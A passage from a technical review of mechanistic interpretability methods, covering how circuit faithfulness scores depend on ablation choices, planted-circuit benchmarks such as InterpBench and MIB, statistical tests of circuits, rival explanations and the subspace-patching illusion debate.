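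Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit reproduces GPT-2's preference on average but not on many individual sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Other circuits show the same sensitivity. One circuit in Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the whole model was mean-ablated, accuracy was roughly 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. With resampling it was 0%, because the other prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% with resampling, but far higher with mean ablation. The low score doesn't refute the original work, which was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

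Faithfulness scores can depend on the type of ablation in newer models too. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits by resampling. When it switched to mean ablation on a Python documentation completion task, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that stayed faithful when the ablation changed generally kept most of the graph. This makes sense, since a smaller circuit leaves more of the network running on replacement values.

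### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Nobody knows which of these scores is closest to the truth for a trained language model, but researchers can calibrate the procedure on networks whose circuit they know. The compiler Tracr makes such networks by translating a short program directly into transformer weights.

One Tracr program, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled network uses only one MLP and one attention head. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to that head, which uses it only to read each token's position. These positions are the same for every input of a given length.

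Even when a program is fully known, whether an edge counts as part of its circuit can depend on the ablation method. Resample ablation replaces the positions the edge carries with the same positions from another input, so the output doesn't change and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions, which makes the output wrong, so the edge is included.

This had already distorted a comparison of methods. Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms, all of which used or approximated resampling, against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation. None recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit that is correct under resampling. All three recovered that circuit perfectly, both on this Tracr program and on a second one.

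Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name next should use zero ablation. One who takes that prediction as given and wants to know how the model picks the name should use mean ablation. This explains some of the variation in the 87% figure, but not the variation due to the number of ABC prompts or the order of averaging, which have nothing to do with what the circuit is supposed to explain.

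### Planting circuits by training

Tracr networks are poor substitutes for real ones because most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share directions in activation space. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers, each to contain a known circuit. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs and the last is a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

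Their training method assigns each step of the program to a component of the network and penalises three kinds of error:

- **Wrong answers.** The network must do the task.
- **Wrong responses to a swap.** Suppose one step of the program counts the x's. The researchers run the program on one input but insert the count from another, then do the same with the activations of the component assigned to counting. Both must give the same output.
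- **Interference from other components.** Swapping the activations of a component with no assigned step must leave the output correct.

The third penalty is new. The researchers found that without it, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so the supposed ground truth was false. They trained their 16 main models with this penalty until all swaps in the validation data gave the right result.

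These circuits also depend on the ablation method. Under mean ablation, only components inside the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation some outside components did too. The training penalty allows an outside component to contribute a constant, which swapping leaves in place and zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

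Planted circuits can be used to test whether faithfulness ranks good circuits above bad ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits known circuits to produce candidates of equal size, then compares their faithfulness with how well they reproduce the model's behaviour on held-out data. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness ranked the worse candidate higher in 4.5% of pairs with resampling, 9.9% with means and 18.2% with zeros. No candidate scored higher than the true circuit on this task, but elsewhere some did while reproducing much less of the behaviour. Resampling may have an advantage here because InterpBench models are trained with the same kind of swap.

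### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most algorithms for finding circuits rank all the edges, so the researcher must decide how many to keep. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares the algorithms at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. All its evaluations use resampling, and part of its test data is private.

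Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do a task, while others wanted every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. MIB therefore has two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. For CPR, the benchmark builds circuits from the edges with the highest scores. For CMD, it uses the edges with the largest scores in either direction.

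The table gives results for IOI. One column is for an InterpBench-style model, whose true edges are known, so the score in that column is the AUROC for separating those edges from the rest.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 Small | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | AUROC, planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
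| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Exact edge patching replaces one edge at a time and records the change in the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates that change for all edges at once by multiplying the difference between the normal and replacement activations by a gradient. The two EAP-IG methods average the gradient over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does. EAP-IG-inputs had the best average results across all tasks and both scores.

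Exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also mention a deeper problem, that the effects of single edges don't add up. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show this on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads take over when the main name-copying heads are ablated. Patching heads one at a time gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. Also holding later components at their normal values, so that nothing could compensate, raised the main heads' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

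Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which a method that averages the rankings of four algorithms raised the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43. Another team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Their method had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI in all four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain EAP had 0.09.

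### What the area scores reward

Circuits that matched the full model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so the 2.30 for exact patching means that its circuits overshoot the full model. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns a ranking by gradient descent, drawing a new circuit size at random at each training step.

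Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Logit differences have no upper limit, so a large overshoot at some circuit sizes can hide poor performance at others. CPR also weights sizes on a linear scale, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half the weight. A random ranking therefore scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness is close to 0 until half the edges are included and then rises to 1, forming a triangle with area ½ × 0.5 × 1.

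Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka circuits with their own method's circuits on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. Their totals give an average CMD of about 0.92 for Matryoshka and 0.24 for their method. MIB's random edge rankings had a CMD of about 0.7, but this figure is only roughly comparable because the new comparison used whole nodes. Matryoshka's lead in CPR therefore comes mostly from overshoot. But its circuits were still more faithful at small sizes when the researchers capped the score at 1, so overshoot doesn't explain all of its advantage.

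The proposed summary measure, the circuit recognition score, uses capping. It also spaces circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more. In one example, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuit sizes onwards, while another recovered none of it until circuits included about 1% of the components, and then overshot.

| Summary | Early ranking | Late ranking |
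|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The capped score suits a researcher looking for a small circuit, but it can't detect overshoot. CMD can detect it, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. These components have large effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find what helps the model, but a circuit meant to explain everything the model does on a task should include these components.

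Reporting the circuit size needed to reach a fixed level of faithfulness avoids the areas, but the result then depends on the level chosen. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, one normally and one with small adversarial changes to its token embeddings, and counted the edges each needed for IOI.

| Faithfulness | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
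| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The normally trained model seems to have the simpler circuit at 70%, but at 95% its circuit needs eight times as many edges as the other model's. The circuit sizes come from a coarse grid, so the tie at 85% may not be exact.

### Do planted circuits resemble learned ones?

Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their InterpBench models are realistic. In the task they illustrate, the weights of one MLP layer have nearly the same distribution as in a normally trained network, whereas Tracr's weights are mostly zero. They also ran all three kinds of network through ACDC, a circuit-finding algorithm that tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. As they ablated more of the components that ACDC had left out of the circuit, the InterpBench models' accuracy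 stayed closer to that of the normally trained networks than the Tracr models' accuracy did.

Both comparisons involve small networks that do a single task. A language model does thousands of tasks with the same components, and a network trained so that nothing outside the circuit matters has no equivalent of GPT-2's backup heads. Gupta and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that a method which fails on these easy cases will also fail on harder ones.

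Their own results give a reason to doubt this. On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly beat an algorithm that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), and also beat plain EAP. But gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap worked. EAP depends on gradients, so it may have failed because of how the circuits were planted. In MIB, EAP did well on several real models, with a CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Llama.

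Exact edge patching shows the opposite mismatch. In MIB's original comparison, it had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 Small, but an AUROC below chance on the planted IOI circuit. Success on a planted circuit is therefore good evidence that the code works and that the method can find at least some circuits. Researchers should investigate a failure before ruling the method out for language models.

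### What to fix and report

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems by reporting several checks instead of one faithfulness score. Having several checks can make it easier to pick a favourable one afterwards, so researchers should settle the following points before measuring anything.

1. **The prompt pairs.** Wang's ABC prompts replace all the names. MIB's version keeps the first two and replaces only the repeated one, so the ablated components still carry both candidate names and the circuit only has to work out which one is right. These are different tasks, although both go by the name IOI.
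2. **The ablation.** State all six choices. A circuit specified as edges needs edge ablation, and one specified at certain token positions needs ablation at all the others. Choose the replacement value according to whether information shared by all the prompts is part of what the circuit should explain.
3. **The score.** Give the raw values for the circuit, the empty circuit and the full model, and say whether the result is a ratio of means or a mean of ratios.
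4. **The circuit size.** Show the whole faithfulness curve on a logarithmic scale, and say whether the edges were ranked by signed or absolute effect.
5. **The spread.** Report the quartiles over prompts and the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer.
6. **A second replacement value.** If it reverses the order of two circuits, the claim that one is better holds only for the original ablation.
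7. **Controls.** Run the same code on a planted circuit, on random circuits of the same size and on reworded prompts.

A result might then read, "We kept the 1,000 edges with the largest absolute EAP-IG scores and resampled all others from ABC prompts at every token position. The mean logit difference was 2.6 for the circuit, 3.0 for the full model and 0.2 for the empty circuit, so the faithfulness, computed as a ratio of means, was 0.86."

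## Testing whether a circuit beats chance and is the only one

A circuit's faithfulness of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits score. If random circuits of the same size reach 0.80, the result is barely better than chance. If a second circuit that shares almost no edges with the first also reaches 0.86, neither is the only circuit for the task.

### Three strict tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns common expectations about circuits into five statistical tests, three of which check a circuit against an ideal.

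**Equivalence** asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. Let Δ be the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's. The null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, as in the study, this means that the circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.

The **independence** test checks whether anything relevant remains outside the circuit. The researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. They measure dependence with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, and get a p-value by shuffling the full model's scores among the prompts.

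The **minimality** test checks whether the circuit has unnecessary edges. The effect δ of an edge is the average absolute change in score when the researchers remove it. To decide how large an effect should be, they add a random path, which they assume is useless, to the circuit, then remove one of the new edges and record the change. The null hypothesis for each edge is that its effect exceeds that of a random added edge more than 90% of the time. Rejecting it means the edge is unnecessary. Because they test every edge, they apply a Bonferroni correction.

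In all three tests the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because a test with too little data will rarely reject any circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two are from compiled Tracr networks, one that reverses a sequence and one that runs the X-Proportion program. The Induction circuit continues repeated patterns in a two-layer model, and the Docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in Python documentation in a four-layer model. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are both in GPT-2 Small. The Greater-Than task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

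| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit outscores the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Always tied |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

(A tick in the paper's own results table marks a pass, although the caption describes it as a rejected null hypothesis.)

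The compiled circuits match their networks exactly, so the researchers counted them as equivalent without running the test. According to the main text, the Docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, but even that pass is doubtful. An appendix lists only the Induction and compiled circuits as minimal, and reports that fewer than half of Docstring's edges matter significantly more than random ones.

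The circuits that failed on minimality had many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues removed edges in order of effect, smallest first, and could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's before faithfulness declined.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The other two tests are easier to pass, and the researcher can adjust their difficulty. The **sufficiency** test compares the candidate's faithfulness with that of random circuits. Researchers build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. The null hypothesis is that the probability of the candidate being more faithful than a random circuit is below 0.9.

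Suppose the candidate beats t of 100 random circuits. If its true probability of winning were exactly 0.9, the chance of doing at least this well would be

$$p = \sum_{k=t}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{100-k}$$

For t = 95 this is 0.058, and for t = 96 it is 0.024, so at a significance level of 0.05 the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. A circuit that is better than 95% of all random circuits would pass this test only about 44% of the time. If a candidate narrowly fails, researchers should therefore draw more random circuits before rejecting it.

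The size of the random circuits matters more than how many there are. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the Induction and Docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Very large random circuits often contain the whole candidate circuit, and those that do should be about as faithful as the candidate. If 20% of the random circuits contain it, the candidate can be expected to beat at most about 80% of them, so Shi and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold accordingly.

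**Partial necessity** compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with the damage from removing a random one. The null hypothesis is that the candidate does more damage at most 90% of the time. All four learned circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from outside the candidate. The Docstring circuit failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model and so could share edges with the candidate.

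This test also gave a strange result for IOI and Greater-Than, where removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone, but only with resample ablation. Resampling every component gives the model's normal output on the other prompt, where neither answer has much of an advantage. Resampling only the circuit leaves the rest of the model working on the original prompt, and some of those components may push towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

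Beating random circuits is not enough either. A random path seldom connects the few components a task needs, so almost any circuit chosen with some care should win. The IOI circuit beat random circuits many times its size even though a fifth of its edges were unnecessary. The comparison also doesn't account for the search that produced the candidate circuit, so a stricter null would repeat that search on a randomised network. Even if a circuit passes all five tests, another circuit may pass them too.

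### A network with two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how rivals arise in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To test each one, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0. With B at 0, the output is A, which equals X, so {A} reproduces the network perfectly. {B} and {A, B} do too. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0.

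Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, which is the only complete description because the network has both pathways. It also leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no reasonable preference can break the tie because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Intervening on single components gives a different result. The table shows the network's output and each circuit's prediction. A component outside a circuit stays at 0, so the circuit predicts that changing that component has no effect.

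| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. But a researcher who ablated only one component at a time would see no change in the output in either case, and might conclude that neither A nor B matters. Setting either one to 1 shows that it can produce the output alone.

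*The Dead Salmons* generalises this with a framework consisting of questions, allowed explanations and an error measure. A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Here the allowed explanations are the four circuits, and the error for each question is the share of inputs on which the circuit's prediction is wrong. Suppose X is 1 half the time. If the only question is what the network normally outputs, three circuits have an error of 0. If all five rows of the table count equally, {A} and {B} each have an average error of 0.2, the empty circuit has 0.7, and only {A, B} has 0.

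When at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can rule out candidate explanations but never add any, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions. If the available questions leave several candidates, the paper recommends reporting all of them ("either pathway suffices") instead of whichever one the search returned. The interventions that would separate the candidates were obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network, where a pathway may be active only in some contexts, is an unsolved problem.

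### Interchange interventions

Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have had if the input had been 1. This is a simple interchange intervention, which tests whether particular neurons implement a particular step of an algorithm. Gupta and colleagues used interchange interventions to train their InterpBench models.

Suppose a researcher believes that a network adds three numbers in two steps, first S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of neurons holds S.

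1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but use the value of S from the source. The result is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source input and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. Run the network on the base input with those activations inserted, and check whether it also outputs 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

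$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{algorithm}(b, s) = \text{network}(b, s)\big]$$

where b is the base, s is the source and 𝒳 is the set of inputs. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of pairs.

This test is harder to pass than an ordinary faithfulness test, because the hypothesis has to predict an output (12) that is correct for neither input. But IIA scores one hypothesis at a time, so even if one scores 1, another with a different algorithm or different neurons could also score 1.

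### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for such rivals. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then explained the network in two ways.

In the circuit-first approach, the researchers ran every possible subnetwork alone and kept those that got every answer right. For each one, they listed all the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that fitted the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or roughly 45,500 explanations. In the algorithm-first approach, they started from two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)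 of 1. Even with only two formulas, they found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Random networks that happened to compute a gate without any training also had multiple explanations.

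These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. The first two differ only at the output neuron, which takes input from two neurons, P and Q. The output neuron computes "not P" in one reading and "Q and not P" in the other. These functions differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on the network's four possible inputs. Forcing both to 0 could distinguish the two readings.

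Some of the algorithm-first rivals differ even less. Four of 56 formulas fitted that same network perfectly. One of the four amounts to "at least one input is on, and not both", and another to "it is not true that both are on or neither is". These two use the same neurons but swap the meanings of 0 and 1. Even after merging them, the location is not unique, because either of two neurons could stand for "at least one input is on".

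It is also unclear how well the counts apply to larger models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that if these problems disappear in language models, someone needs to show why.

### Faithful circuits with little in common

A language model has far too many circuits to enumerate, but a researcher can search for one that differs from those already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 Small. They learned which edges to keep by gradient descent, with a loss that rewards good performance inside the circuit, poor performance outside it and a small number of edges. They then added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits:

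$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o \mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}$$

where each λ sets the weight of a term. Unless they stated otherwise, they set every edge outside the circuit to zero. They call a circuit that works under this condition a sheaf.

On IOI, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges that appeared in either. Circuits from 20 runs averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 were in every circuit. Other tasks, including Docstring and several grammar tests, also had pairs of circuits with low overlap.

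One argument that many separate mechanisms support each task is mathematical. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that, under mild assumptions, some very different sets of edges must add up to nearly the same output. If the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin, a small difference in output won't change its answer.

The 4.1% overlap, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance, is about twice what chance would give. The two circuits share 96 edges, while two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges, would share about 46. Twenty random sets of the average size would have practically no edges common to all of them, so the 11 edges shared by all 20 circuits are a sign of a shared core. Those 11 edges were more than 90% accurate by themselves.

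The two circuits also differ from A and B in the OR network, where removing one pathway leaves the output intact. Removing either circuit from GPT-2 reduced its accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, although the rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges. Either the few shared edges are crucial or the remaining parts of the model interfere.

Chen and colleagues reduced the core further, to three edges that form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. This path alone was 86.7% accurate. When they banned all three edges, the search no longer found a good circuit for IOI. When they treated the two sentence patterns ("Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John") as separate tasks, it still found a good circuit for each. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. It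 also shows that whether an edge is indispensable depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

Three edges are suspiciously few for a task that seems to require comparing names. Wang and colleagues classified the head in question as one that suppresses the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information about where to attend, so it should spread its attention evenly. It may then penalise each name once per appearance, which would favour the name that appears only once. That name is the right answer, but the circuit would have reached it without GPT-2's usual method.

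Accuracy can't detect such shortcuts, because it only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. Another experiment in the paper suggests that a stricter measure would leave fewer competing circuits. The researchers searched for IOI circuits with a different method, Edge Pruning. When they optimised for the task alone, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When the circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to edges that preserve the overall output rather than the task itself. The framework in *The Dead Salmons* would also predict more agreement, since whether a circuit matches every probability is a more demanding question than whether it performs the task.

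Some differences between circuits come from arbitrary choices in the search rather than from the model. ACDC, which removes edges one by one, gave different IOI circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads of each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges under resampling, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. Repeating a search with such details changed takes little compute and shows which edges are stable. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits as meaningful, but see each as one possible realisation.

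### The subspace-patching illusion

Interchange interventions can also mislead when researchers apply them to a direction in activation space instead of whole neurons. Networks often seem to store a feature as a direction, so it makes sense to replace only the part of an activation that lies along it. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

$$\text{act}_{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot \text{act}_{\text{source}} - v \cdot \text{act}_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

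Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction for which this patch best produces the intended change in output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even though the model does not normally use the direction. Their toy network copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

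$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so it is dormant. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ spreads the difference of 4 in h₁ equally over both units, giving h = (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the value in h₃. But h₃ is still 1, and the output changed only because the patch used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

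The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. On the IOI task, some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

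| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output. Patching the whole MLP, including this direction, slightly strengthens the right answer, so the direction is unlikely to carry the signal in normal operation. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search clearly produced a false positive.

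The problem is likely to be common. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP have no effect on its output, so there are many disconnected directions to exploit. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that could change a recalled fact, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. This may also explain why some methods can edit a fact by changing a layer where the model does not seem to store it.

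### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how a network represents information. Activations from real inputs generally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part.

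Their example is the toy network's h₃, which both teams consider the true path. The output doesn't change if h₃ rises by 2 while h₂ falls by 1, so the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaving a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the right answer.

The result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The patched output is then 5, which removes the discrepancy, although a footnote in the reply predicts that rescaling would make it larger. The illusory direction also gives 5 in this version of the test, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output, so the toy network can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues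 note that rotating its hidden units would exchange the roles of the faithful and illusory directions, and they base their argument on real models.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch made the model switch to the wrong name on at most 4.2% of prompts, whereas GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They would call this a failed search, since their own work often reaches an IIA of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Patching the residual-stream direction switched the answer on 74.8% of prompts.

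Both sides agree that the patch changes the output but disagree about what this is evidence of. The patch is enough to show that a direction can be used to steer GPT-2, but showing that GPT-2 itself uses the direction also requires the evidence in the other rows of the table, and preferably the same search on random weights.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

DAS looks only for linear directions, but a network might store a feature nonlinearly. Allowing nonlinear alignment maps between activations and the steps of an algorithm would catch such cases. But *The Dead Salmons* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that with such maps, existing methods like DAS can produce explanations even for random networks.

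As with powerful probes, a sufficiently flexible map can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, provided each input produces a different activation. The map can identify the input from its activation, work out the algorithm's next step, and write back whatever activation leads to the required output. A perfect IIA is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the map, for example to linear functions. That restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and the experiment can't confirm it.

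### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues found that papers on circuits routinely describe discovering "the circuit" for a task. This wording suits realists, who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm and want to identify it. These experiments don't refute that belief. The OR network has a definite structure that the right interventions reveal, but finding a faithful, minimal circuit is not enough to identify that structure.

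On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a tool for prediction and control, and two different explanations can be equally good. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. On this view, having 45,000 explanations of XOR is not a problem if each one predicts the network's behaviour.

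However, rival circuits that make the same predictions in the tests already run often make different predictions in new ones. Suppose the OR network's output were a harmful behaviour, and a developer who had found the circuit {A} tried to prevent it by disabling A. Although the circuit is perfectly faithful, this would fail because the behaviour would continue through B. A pragmatist therefore doesn't need a unique explanation, but does need to test each candidate on the interventions it is meant to guide.

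## Testing whether a finding holds on other inputs and tasks

Researchers find a circuit on one set of prompts and usually test it on more prompts of the same kind. If the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.86 on sentences about Mary and John, we still don't know how it will do on sentences with three people, or with "Person X" and "Person Y". To find out, researchers can take an explanation found on one kind of input and score it on another. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because the model may handle the new inputs with a different mechanism, or the search may have returned a different version of the same one.

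### The transfer test

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) runs this test on circuits. The same steps work for any explanation with a numerical score.

1. Write variants of the task that each change one thing, such as the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. For example, a sum can have three numbers instead of two, or coloured boxes can replace lettered ones.
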